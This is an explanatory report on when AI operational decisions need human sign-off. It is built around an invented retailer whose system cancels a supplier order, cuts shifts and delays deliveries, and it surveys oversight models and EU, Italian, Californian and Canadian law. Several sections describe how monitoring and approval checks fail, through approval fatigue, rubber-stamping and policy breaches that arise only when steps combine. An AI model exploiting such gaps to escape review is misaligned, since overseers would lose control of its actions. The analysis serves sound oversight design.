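# Human sign-off for AI decisions that affect several departments and outside parties

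## How an automated decision can pass every internal check and still harm people

Human sign-off means that a named person with the power to refuse must authorise an automated decision before it takes effect. Lenders and public bodies have long used it for individual loan applications and benefit claims. Companies now also let AI systems control stock, staffing and deliveries, where a single decision can affect employees, suppliers and customers on the same day. Organisations therefore have to settle when these decisions need sign-off and whether the people affected should learn of them early enough to object.

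The example used throughout is an invented retailer whose AI operations system forecasts demand and acts on its own forecasts. The system predicts weak sales for a range of garden furniture. It cancels an order with a supplier, cuts shifts in the warehouse that would have received the goods, and moves the delivery dates of customers who have already paid, so that fewer lorries go out half-empty.

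Each action goes through a check in the department that is responsible for it. The purchasing check confirms that the contract still allows cancellation and that the order is within the system's spending authority. The personnel check confirms that the new rota respects notice periods and contracted hours. The customer service check confirms that the new dates fall within the terms of sale. All three checks pass, but none of them adds up the effects across the departments, and no person sees the whole decision.

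Suppose the forecast is wrong and sales hold up. The retailer reinstates what it can of the order, offers the shifts again and apologises to its customers. In the example, the remaining harm comes to 400,000 euros.

| Who bears it | Harm that cannot be undone | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | €250,000 | Materials for the order, and production time that no other buyer took up |
| Staff | €30,000 | Lost shifts and what followed from them, such as late rent |
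| Customers | €60,000 | Missed occasions and hurried purchases elsewhere |
| Retailer | €60,000 | Lost sales and lost custom |
| Total | €400,000 | |

Putting a single euro figure on late rent or a spoiled family occasion is crude, and the example does so only to allow comparison. How the harm is divided matters more here than the total. The retailer bears 15 per cent, and the other 85 per cent falls on people who took no part in the decision. A retailer that looked only at its own accounts would therefore record a loss of just 60,000 euros.

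The invented system combines functions that real retailers already automate. An Albertsons data analyst told Fortune (2025) that the supermarket chain predicts daily inbound shipments and matches store labour to them. Best Buy's AI support assistant can change delivery schedules, according to Anadolu Agency's *How leading retailers worldwide are putting AI to work*. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from Pactum AI to automate many of its supplier negotiations.

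### What the checks establish

A decision is internally valid when it passes every check the organisation has set. Passing shows that the system had authority to act, that the action complied with the written rules, and that the data arrived in the right format. These checks are worth having, and software does them well. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, explain that a structured request from one program to another names an operation and its details, so the receiving service can verify who is calling, test the format, enforce a policy and keep a record. The retailer's purchasing software can refuse a cancellation from a system without purchasing rights, or one that arrives after the contract's cut-off date.

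Internal checks can leave open whether the rules suit the case. According to Li and Zhao's *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026), organisations usually write down what to do under normal conditions but seldom record the incident in which the same action went wrong. One of their examples is a customer-service policy of showing empathy before discussing a solution. The policy fails when a customer only wants to know the size of the refund and repeated sympathy makes them angrier. Experienced staff know the exception, but the AI system receives only the policy. Li and Zhao distinguish this gap from another, in which everyone knows which factor matters but nobody has its value for the present case. The retailer's cancellation rule could have both problems. An experienced buyer might know that this supplier makes the furniture to order and cannot sell it elsewhere, which the contract clause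 doesn't mention. Or the rule might mention the supplier's dependence on the retailer while the system has no figure for it.

A separate problem arises when the steps of a workflow each comply with policy but break it in combination. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes cases of this. In the simplest, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, and each one passes, but the day's total is $270. In another, an insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The referral check runs when the file shows $210,000 and is not repeated when a later document adds a claim of $75,000. The paper argues that greater accuracy at each step cannot help, because no single step has the information that would reveal the breach. The cases are constructed,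 so they show that the problem can occur, but the paper does not estimate how often companies run into it.

The retailer's problem is harder to fix than the one Kurady and colleagues analyse. In their example, a purchasing agent breaks an existing daily limit, and the fix is a check that keeps a running total. The retailer has no limit on combined harm. To set one, someone would have to decide which effects to count and how to weigh a worker's lost shift against a supplier's idle machines. The retailer would also have to regroup its records. Kurady and colleagues point out that a total is useless if the system adds up the wrong events, and the retailer files events by order, employee and customer, not by the forecast that connects the three actions. Passing three checks does not confirm the decision three times, because all three actions rest on that forecast and none of the checks tests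 it.

An automated decision can also cause losses for others. A spending limit covers only the retailer's own money, and cancelling an order reduces spending, so the limit can never stop a cancellation, however much the supplier loses. *Amazon and Walmart Are Turning Retail Efficiency Into Someone Else's Expense*, an article on the trade news site PYMNTS, describes a similar shift, in which Walmart's investment in robotics may improve its own economics while suppliers have to spend more on packaging, infrastructure and working capital. Causing such a loss is not always wrong, since a supplier that signed a cancellation clause accepted some risk and may have charged for it, but warehouse staff and customers had less room to bargain. In either case, the internal checks don't measure these losses, so someone relying on them alone cannot tell whether a cancellation will cost others a little or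 ruin them.

### Authorising a decision and contesting it

Discussions of human oversight often merge the question of who inside an organisation must authorise a decision with the question of what affected parties may know about it and whether they can bring a challenge to someone with the power to change it. Current law imposes some duties of each kind, but the two questions have different answers and need different procedures.

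An automated decision can pass every internal check and still harm people because the person who gives an AI system its task is often not the person harmed by the result. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel and a workplace agent that edits a record several colleagues share. The operator may hold a complete technical log while the passenger has had no notice, has no reference number for the action and knows of no way to get it corrected. The paper follows a delegated action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. Sign-off belongs to the checkpoint stage and challenges to the contestation stage, and a system can have either without the other. Zhu and Cai also distinguish affected people from the person or institution that delegates authority, and conclude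 that affected people need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy.

The retailer could use managerial approval or advance notice alone. With approval alone, an operations director reads the whole plan on Monday morning, considers it carefully and signs. The supplier, which stands to lose 250,000 euros, has no say in the decision and receives a cancellation with no reasons and no address for a reply. With notice alone, the system sends the supplier, the warehouse staff and the customers the plan and the reasons for it two days ahead, and names an employee who can stop it. If nobody objects, the plan takes effect without anyone at the retailer having authorised it.

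*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) lists what a right to contest requires: a channel that people can find and use, a prompt and impartial review, and an explanation with a remedy. People must also know that there is something to contest. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that individuals may not be aware that an automated decision concerns them. For example, a customer whose sofa arrives a week late may blame traffic rather than an automated decision.

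Both safeguards need a usable record. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a person who believes that an agent acted wrongly has to reconstruct what the organisation authorised, who authorised it, on what basis, and which content influenced the decision. The checks that allow or block an action do not provide this information, so a separate audit record is needed. If the retailer stores only "cancellation permitted", the supplier cannot find out that a forecast was the reason, and so cannot offer evidence that might change the outcome, such as the fact that three other shops have just raised their orders.

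### Three forms of human oversight

People in an organisation can have different roles in an automated decision, and the usual labels for those roles are ambiguous. The European Commission's expert group recommended "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command" approaches. Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* reports that the group defined the first as a capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, and added that this is often neither possible nor desirable. Much of the confusion about these labels comes from treating a capability to intervene as a duty to approve, which is a stronger requirement.

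Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test by asking what happens if the person does nothing. When a person is in the loop, the decision cannot take effect without that person's contribution. They compare this role to a gate, and sign-off in this report always means a gate. When a person is on the loop, the system produces its decision by default, and the person can prevent or change it. If the retailer's purchasing manager goes to lunch, a cancellation that needs approval waits. If the manager only has an hour to veto it, the cancellation goes out.

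The remaining form is review of overall results, in which a person sets objectives and studies aggregate performance. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) call this "over the loop" in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. At the retailer, this might be a monthly meeting that compares forecasts with sales, counts the cancellations that turned out to be mistakes, and tightens the limits on the system. Such a meeting can improve next month's decisions, but it does not help the supplier who lost this month's order. Baum and Laux add that elapsed time is not the deciding factor. If the retailer held all cancellations until a Friday review, that review could still stop each one.

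Darapaneni and colleagues describe how each form of human oversight can fail. Approving every decision is the strongest control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions. Supervision saves labour but depends on attention that fades. Reviewing results scales well but detects harm to individuals late. They recommend combining the forms according to the stakes. A retailer could, for example, require approval for cancellations but only supervise delivery changes.

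Requiring human review does not settle what the reviewer is supposed to contribute. Li and Zhao observe that "complex cases go to a human" leaves complexity undefined, whereas an instruction to escalate when the system cannot tell what a customer needs gives the human a task. Similarly, "a manager must approve cancellations" does not specify what the manager must find out, such as whether the supplier can resell the goods. The file matters as much as the instruction. Kurady and colleagues work through an insurance case in which the initial file holds five facts that bear on the decision, but successive summaries drop four of them. An underwriter reads the last summary carefully and approves. The decision passes the check "has an authorised person reviewed this?", even though the five facts together would have supported a different decision.

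### From scoring tools to agents

Much of this vocabulary comes from an earlier kind of system, such as a credit-scoring tool that produces a number, which a loan officer uses to decide. Darapaneni and colleagues divide the process into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A scoring tool covers prediction and perhaps recommendation, although a lender who always follows the score has in effect let the tool decide. An AI agent, meaning a system that plans steps and carries them out through other software, can cover all four stages.

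Trumpler and colleagues distinguish an agent's authority, the set of decisions it may make, from its autonomy, how independently it makes them in practice. The two tend to grow together in such systems, but the retailer's system shows why authority deserves separate attention. The purchasing department gave the system the right to cancel orders, the personnel department the right to change rotas, and customer service the right to move deliveries. Each grant was reasonable, but nobody granted, or considered, the power to do all three at once based on one forecast.

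Agents also remove the pause in which a person used to read the output. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the in-the-loop and on-the-loop models come from systems with identifiable points at which a human could step in. An agent working across several company systems may take dozens of small actions, and Darapaneni and colleagues consider it impossible to approve each one. An organisation can still require approval for the few actions that change something for other people. Shi and DiFranzo make the same distinction for agents that work through web pages. They argue that asking for permission at every click defeats the purpose of delegating, and that a stop just before a hard-to-reverse submission focuses attention on the step that matters. Actions that cross systems are also harder to reverse, because one system may offer an undo button after another has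 already sent a message. The retailer can quickly restore the order in its own database, but the supplier may already have given the production slot away.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what the retailer should have done on that Monday. Some think a person must make any decision that seriously affects people. Others would require sign-off only above a set level of risk and let the system handle the rest. A third group would let a system act once it has passed its checks, and focus on finding and correcting mistakes afterwards. A fourth would tell the supplier, the staff and the customers first, and let them object before anything happens.

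## The case for requiring a human decision whenever people are seriously affected

People who hold this position would have stopped the retailer's plan on Monday morning until a person with the power to refuse it had made a decision, because the plan would seriously affect people. They would have done so however accurate the system was and whatever the drawbacks of waiting.

The idea of requiring a human decision is much older than today's AI. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automatically produced profile, and the EU's data protection directive of 1995 gave people a right not to be subject to some purely automated decisions. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely or justified it properly. Its defenders appeal to a person's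 capacity to judge the unusual case, the need for someone to answer for a decision, and what people owe one another. They often combine these arguments, but a more accurate machine weakens some of them much more than others.

### A person can see that the rule does not fit

Aristotle held that laws must be general, that they will not suit every case, and that a fair judge then corrects the law as its author would have done. Reuben Binns applies a similar idea to software in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), which connects human review with individual justice, the principle that each case deserves assessment on its own merits. A system that learns from past cases assesses a new one by the features they share, but a person can notice a feature that nobody thought to record. For example, the buyer knows that the garden furniture supplier has no other customer.

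However, if the purchasing system had a figure for each supplier's dependence on the retailer, the buyer would lose this advantage. Buyers also generalise, since an experienced buyer's feeling about a supplier comes from earlier suppliers. Huq considers the complaints that machine decisions are not individual enough and not accurate enough, and finds that neither supports a general right to a human decision.

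A reviewer also has to be more selective about overruling a more accurate system. Suppose a person reviews 1,000 decisions and corrects 60 per cent of the system's errors, and that wrongly reversing a good decision does as much harm as missing a bad one. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time, the reviewer corrects 30 of its 50 errors, so review does more good than harm only if the reviewer wrongly reverses fewer than 30 of the 950 good decisions. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, the reviewer corrects six of its ten errors and can wrongly reverse fewer than six of the 990 good decisions. Experiments are needed to show whether real reviewers are this selective.

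Part of the argument from judgment still holds even when the forecast is accurate. Suppose the retailer had correctly predicted that the furniture would not sell. The supplier would still have been left with materials and idle production time. Who should bear that loss is a question of fairness, and a better forecast would not settle it. Somebody could write a rule for dividing such losses and have the system apply it, but that person would have made the judgment in advance for all suppliers at once, and may have made it badly for this one. The argument is therefore weak as a claim that people predict better, but much stronger as a claim that someone has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

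### Someone must be answerable

A company can be liable for a decision that no person made. Employment lawyer Santaniello (2025) points out in *Lavoro e AI, il licenziamento non vale se l'algo è scorretto*, on the Italian business blog Econopoly, that employers always remain responsible for decisions made with the support of AI. She adds that a worker dismissed by an algorithm usually has no access to its code, so the burden shifts to the employer to prove that it worked correctly. Such rules would be enough if the argument were only about who is liable.

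Answerability also requires a person who could have chosen otherwise, who can say why they did not, and whom the injured party can question and blame. A supplier who asks why the retailer cancelled the order may hear that forecast sales fell below a threshold. That is what caused the cancellation, but it is not a reason anyone acted on, and the supplier cannot argue with it.

This argument holds even if machines make few mistakes. If a system wrongs only one supplier in a thousand, that supplier has as much claim to an answer as if mistakes were common. But greater accuracy means more review for each mistake, because someone has to consider the other 999 cases to be able to answer for this one. An organisation might reasonably prefer to name a director who answers for the system as a whole, including its threshold and its record of mistakes. Defenders of a human decision reply that this director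 can explain the policy but never considered this supplier. That seems right, and it matters more as the harm becomes larger and more specific to one party. For a delivery two days late, an explanation of the policy is probably all that anyone wants.

Requiring a human decision can also put the blame on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator is held responsible for the failure of a system they had little control over. For example, if a purchasing manager has to approve 200 cancellations a day, the company can blame the manager for any of them, even though the manager had no time to consider each one. The argument from answerability therefore requires that the person who signs off has the time, information and authority to refuse.

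### People are owed judgment by another person

The third argument is about respect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson concede that the argument from human insight will weaken as technology improves. They argue instead that people who pass judgment in a democracy should themselves be open to judgment. A juror can imagine being on trial, and a manager who dismisses someone can also be dismissed. They therefore have a stake in how people judge one another, which a machine does not have.

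This argument holds however accurate machines become, which is its great strength, but its defenders must therefore accept some extra mistakes. Suppose that managers wrongly dismiss four workers in a hundred and a machine only two. If managers must decide, two more people wrongly lose their jobs, and they might well have preferred the machine. Huq considers people's interest in taking part in a decision and hearing the reasons for it, and again finds that this does not support a general right to a human decision. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, as the usual answer to worries about fairness, privacy and discrimination. He is writing mainly about decisions by the state, which can imprison people or withhold benefits, so his conclusion does not automatically apply to a retailer. But a supplier facing ruin would gain more from a properly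 tested forecast than from a manager who signs without reading.

The argument from respect is strongest when a decision judges someone, for example as a lazy worker, an unreliable applicant or a dishonest claimant. It is weaker when a decision affects people without judging them. The retailer's system cut warehouse shifts because it forecast low sales of garden furniture, without assessing the staff. Many workers would still want a person to consider them before their pay fell, but their complaint would be that nobody did, not that a machine judged them. Most existing law addresses the complaint about being judged by a machine, which explains much of what it leaves out.

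### What the law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but a human has to be involved only after the decision and on request. Proposals to loosen the article are under discussion, but it remains in force in this form.

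The rule covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so a company might try to escape it by having an employee confirm whatever the software produces. The EU's data protection authorities ruled this out in guidelines adopted in 2018, which say that oversight must be more than a token gesture and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied the same idea to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud, and found that the limited human involvement in those decisions was little more than a symbolic act.

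The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay. A woman whose loan application had failed asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges worried that otherwise the applicant would get no explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the lender did not know how the score worked. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. After SCHUFA, having a person make the final decision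 is no defence if that person nearly always follows the score. The court set no threshold for how often a person may follow the score.

Other laws go beyond banning full automation and require a person to make the decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 does this for people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. According to Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, and any decision that does equivalent harm. The platform must have enough staff with the competence and authority to override its systems, and may not dismiss or otherwise punish them for doing so. This last rule is unusual and sensible, since reviewers who fear for their jobs are unlikely to contradict a system their employer has paid for. The worker must receive written reasons by the day the decision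 takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. Most of these rights also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

The directive binds companies only through national law, and most governments are late. In late November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted three countries that had adopted the necessary legislation (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft. The Hungarian news site 444, citing EUobserver, adds Lithuania, so four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the directive. The European Commission can take the other governments to court, and the penalties can be large. In 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in adopting rules on whistle-blowers. Until Germany adopts its law, a courier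 in Berlin cannot rely on the directive against a private platform and has to fall back on the GDPR.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required human decisions in the federal administration since 2019. Departments complete a questionnaire that places each automated system at one of four impact levels, based on how serious its effects are and how easily they can be reversed. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, people must intervene at defined points and a human must make the final decision. The assessment covers the economic interests of "entities" as well as individuals, so harm to a company can raise a system's level. The directive does not apply to private businesses.

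### The laws of 2026

Italy went furthest in 2026 with Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October, which applies to employment decisions from 23 October. According to K&L Gates' *Artificial Intelligence In The Workplace* (2026), Article 41 prohibits basing performance assessments, disciplinary measures, or decisions to begin, change or end an employment relationship solely on automated processing. A natural person with effective and autonomous power to decide must make the final decision. The law firm advises employers to check that this person can understand the information behind the output, consider the worker's individual circumstances and depart from the recommendation. The lawyer Ugo Ettore Di Stefano says in Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026) that a human signature under the algorithm's decision will not be enough, and that the company will have to show a real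 process behind it.

In *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, the labour-law specialist Dagnino argues that this adds only modestly to the GDPR, since Article 22 already forbids most fully automated dismissals. He sees the main gain as preventing Italian employers from claiming that a contract makes such a decision necessary. The worker's consent does not justify the decision either. Dagnino also finds two weaknesses in the drafting. Employers may still let software reject job applicants in the early rounds, although rejection hurts an applicant just as much in the first round as in the last. He asks whether software could cut the field to two people and leave a manager to choose between them on the software's advice. The decree also uses both "final decision" and "definitive decision", which he fears could give employers a way to avoid the requirement in other areas too.

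California asks for less. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a broader bill, and its rules begin on 1 July 2027. The full text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, creates three situations for an employer that disciplines or dismisses someone:

- If the employer would rely solely on an automated system, the law prohibits the decision.
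- If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, a human must corroborate it. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.
- If the employer relies on the output to a lesser degree, neither duty applies.

The law allows the reviewer to work from the supervisor's evaluations, the personnel file, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. But it also allows the reviewer to use only the data that produced the output, which is a real weakness. If a warehouse scanner failed to record half of a worker's parcels, the worker's score will be low, and a reviewer who checks it against the scanner's data will find that it matches. A reviewer who asks the supervisor might discover the fault.

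It is also unclear when an employer relies "primarily" on a system, because the law does not define the word. An analysis in the National Law Review predicts litigation on the point. Employers gain from claiming that the software was only one factor among several, since the duty to corroborate then no longer applies. The legislature partly anticipated this by placing the burden of proof on the employer once someone has shown that a system was used, but the drafting is untidy. According to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026), the version of the bill before it in April also covered "deactivation", the closing of a worker's account. The duties in the signed law no longer mention deactivation, but the clause on the burden of proof still refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits dismissal. A court will presumably read dismissal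 into the clause, though an employer's lawyer could argue otherwise.

Unlike these laws, which require a human decision or a human check, the EU's AI Act mostly requires that people be able to control the system. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require anyone to confirm a result before it takes effect, except in some uses of biometric identification. A system that acts by default while a trained employee watches it could therefore comply.

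Those duties are not yet in force. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include many employment decisions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new date for these uses as 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, attributes the change to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Italy's decree therefore took effect more than a year before the European rules it was meant to accompany.

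### What happens when an organisation breaks the rules

| Law | What the person must do | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a meaningful part, with authority to change the result | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; compensation |
| Platform Work Directive | Take the decision; reply to a request for review within two weeks | The same ceiling for fines; correction within two weeks or compensation |
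| Canada's directive, levels III and IV | Make the final decision | Measures by the Treasury Board within government |
| Italy, Article 41 | Make the final decision with autonomous power | The decision is void |
| California, SB 947 | Corroborate an output on which the employer primarily relies | Civil penalty of $500 per violation; court orders |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

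Software might recommend dismissing a warehouse worker for a low productivity score, and a supervisor might click "approve" after eight seconds without opening the file. In Milan the dismissal would probably be void, and Italian employment law generally entitles a worker whose dismissal is void to their job back with lost pay. In Los Angeles after July 2027, the employer would have broken the duty to corroborate and would face a $500 penalty. The Labor Commissioner could order temporary relief, and a public prosecutor could ask a court for an injunction and punitive damages, but the worker would depend largely on one of these officials taking up the case.

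Another commentary in the National Law Review regards this as the law's main defect. Employees cannot sue under the act for lost wages or emotional distress. According to the commentary, they can claim civil penalties on the state's behalf under a separate California statute, but the analysis for employers says only that such claims may be attempted. A bill before the US Congress would let individuals sue for up to $20,000 per violation, or $40,000 if wilful or repeated, but it has little support.

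Voiding a decision may protect the worker at least as well as a large fine. A data protection authority can impose a fine only after it learns of the case, decides to investigate and proves the breach, and the money goes to the state. Voiding the decision gives the worker a direct reason to complain and the employer a direct reason to keep proof that somebody thought about the case. However, a court can void a dismissal and restore the contract, but it cannot return a production slot that a supplier has already lost.

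A union can also waive the Californian protections in a collective agreement, provided that the agreement does so explicitly, sets out pay and conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. A union might have good reason to do this if it negotiates stronger rules. Italian workers have no equivalent option, since consent cannot replace the human decision.

### The retailer under these laws

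The retailer carried out its plan without anyone's approval, and it may have broken none of these laws.

The warehouse staff have the best claim. The personnel system used their personal data to assign shifts, and no human took part. If the hours stay within the contract, each worker's legal position is unchanged, so Article 22 applies only if losing shifts affects them in a way comparable to a legal effect. Under the 2018 guidelines, this depends on how far a decision alters someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices and how long the effect lasts. Losing one shift would probably not qualify, but losing a quarter of one's income for two months probably would. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group, €2.6 million, partly over a scoring system that decided which riders could book the better time slots. So an authority can treat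 access to working hours as significant. The retailer might still argue that automatic scheduling is necessary to carry out employment contracts with hundreds of people. If it succeeded, it would still owe workers human intervention when they asked for it, but the shift might be over by then.

Article 41 of the Italian decree covers changes to the employment relationship, but the sources disagree about whether these include changes to rotas. Domani's *Decreto sull'Ai, ecco come funzioneranno i controlli su lavoro, scuola e professioni* interprets the article as covering the assignment of tasks, and gives the example of an algorithm that always gives one employee bad shifts. An employer would argue that moving hours around within a contract is ordinary management and does not change the employment relationship. Article 42 applies more clearly, because it requires employers to include software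 that affects how work is organised in the workplace risk assessment, and K&L Gates gives scheduling tools as an example. But that assessment covers fatigue, stress and accidents, not whether a forklift driver can pay the rent.

The Platform Work Directive does not protect the retailer's staff. *Lavoro mediante piattaforma digitale* (Benincasa, 2026), which discusses the draft Italian legislation, explains that a business must provide the kind of service that makes it a digital labour platform, and that using software to organise work is not enough. Lavori Pubblici's *D.Lgs. 208/2026* (2026), which describes the final decree, lists the conditions, all of which must be met: a service provided at least partly at a distance by electronic means, at a recipient's request, with paid work as an essential component and automated systems to monitor or direct that work. A shop that employs its own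 warehouse staff does not fit this description. The directive might fully protect a courier who delivers the same furniture through an app, but it does not protect the person who loads the van.

California's duty to corroborate does not cover the shift cuts, because they are neither discipline nor dismissal. It would apply only if the retailer cut hours as a punishment, for instance for low scores. The law's definition of an automated decision system is broad enough to include scheduling software, and it forbids using such a system to break labour law or punish people for exercising their rights, but it allows ordinary cuts for lack of demand. Yet by the estimate in the National Law Review's more critical commentary, about four in ten US workers receive their schedules or assignments from automated systems.

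The AI Act might eventually help. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that make decisions affecting the terms of work-related relationships, and systems that allocate tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits. The retailer would point to the second category and say its system falls outside it, because it allocates shifts according to a forecast for furniture. Its staff would point to the first. Even if the staff were right, the Act would require the retailer to have people able to oversee the system, but would not require one of them to make the decision.

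The supplier is in a worse position, although it bears most of the harm. The GDPR protects natural persons, not companies. A carpenter trading under her own name could at least argue that a cancellation that wiped out her income was a significant automated decision about her. A firm with forty employees cannot make that argument. Its employees cannot make it either, because the retailer's system made no decision about them. The supplier is left with its contract, which allowed the cancellation. Since 2019, EU law has prohibited larger buyers from cancelling orders for perishable food at less than thirty days' notice to smaller suppliers, whether a person or a machine decides, but that rule does not cover garden furniture.

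Customers have data-protection rights, but few could use Article 22 here, because moving a delivery by a week will seldom affect someone as seriously as refusing them a loan. The losses are also spread across so many customers that hardly anyone would lose enough to make a claim worthwhile.

None of these laws requires anyone to add up a decision's effects on different groups. Article 22 concerns a decision about an individual, and the Italian and Californian laws concern an employer and a worker. The Platform Work Directive requires an evaluation of how automated decisions affect workers at least every two years, but that evaluation doesn't have to cover suppliers or customers. Canada's directive comes closest, since its impact level depends on effects on individuals, communities and entities, but it applies only within the federal government.

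The retailer could therefore have a person decide on every part of the plan and still miss the harm. Suppose a manager in each of the three departments has real authority to refuse that department's part, considers it carefully and approves it. The personnel manager would satisfy even the Italian standard. But none of the three would have any reason to question the forecast, which the automated checks would not test either.

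## The case for sign-off only above a set level of risk

If three managers had each reviewed their part of the retailer's plan, they would have spent time on it without examining the forecast. People who want sign-off only above a set level of risk regard this as a waste of capable people's attention, which organisations cannot easily get more of. They would let most automated decisions take effect without approval, and require sign-off for the few where a review is likely to prevent enough harm to justify the attention it takes.

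### Why fewer reviews can catch more mistakes

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares a safeguard that refers five of an AI coding agent's actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. Under the second, the reviewer is approving out of habit by the three-hundredth routine request, and a dangerous action gets through with the rest. Turan simulated this with 125 possible actions and a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20 per cent. When the reviewer could handle 25 reviews before tiring, referring every action let through 57 per cent of the dangerous ones, while referring 64 per cent of actions let through 42 per cent. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in real reviewers.

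This fatigue is a familiar complaint. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes repeated approval requests wearing down scrutiny until review becomes a reflex, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls the result "approval fatigue". Experiments on how often reviewers catch mistakes in practice are discussed later.

Each request also delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that share one person, who can answer at most one question at a time. It adds separate penalties for interrupting the person, for the time an answer takes, and for each period in which a task stays unfinished. The best order for answering depends on everything in the queue, so no method that scores each agent separately is optimal. On 864 invented cases, a method that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other had a penalty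 18 to 31 per cent lower on average than three common rules for when to ask. At the retailer, a needless question about a delivery slot may take the manager only a minute but still hold up the supplier's cancellation.

The UK government takes a similar approach to its own spending. According to the Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework*, most departments get higher limits for 2026–27 on how much they can spend without asking the Treasury. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) with companies. The framework calls continuous human oversight of every agent impractical at scale and recommends human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

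### How a delegation limit works

A delegation limit divides a system's possible actions in advance. The system acts inside the limit, asks at the boundary, and stops outside it. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the area inside the limit a "delegation envelope". In their example, an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves may hold a seat on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the extra fare is below a cap. If the extra fare is close to the cap, the agent asks. It may not buy a ticket or change an international trip without approval.

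Their definition, without the subscripts for time, is:

Envelope = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

Here A is the set of actions available to the system, a is one of those actions, and ∧ means "and". The four Greek letters stand for conditions that are either true or false:

- σ(a): the action is what the person actually asked for.
- ε(a): it rests on evidence that the organisation accepts, such as a current price and not last month's.
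- π(a): it follows the permitted procedure.
- ι(a): the system has the authority to take it.

An action lies inside the envelope only if all four conditions hold. The retailer's cancellation would probably qualify, because the retailer wanted less unsold stock, the forecast was recent, the system checked the contract before cancelling, and the purchasing department had given it the right to cancel. None of the conditions concerns the supplier's loss. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that "authorised" in their definition means authorised under the organisation's policy, and that a harmful policy can authorise harmful actions.

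In practice a system often cannot be sure that the conditions hold, for example when it has to interpret a vague instruction. Armesto and Kolb therefore give another version, in which the action is inside the envelope if

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(s(a))

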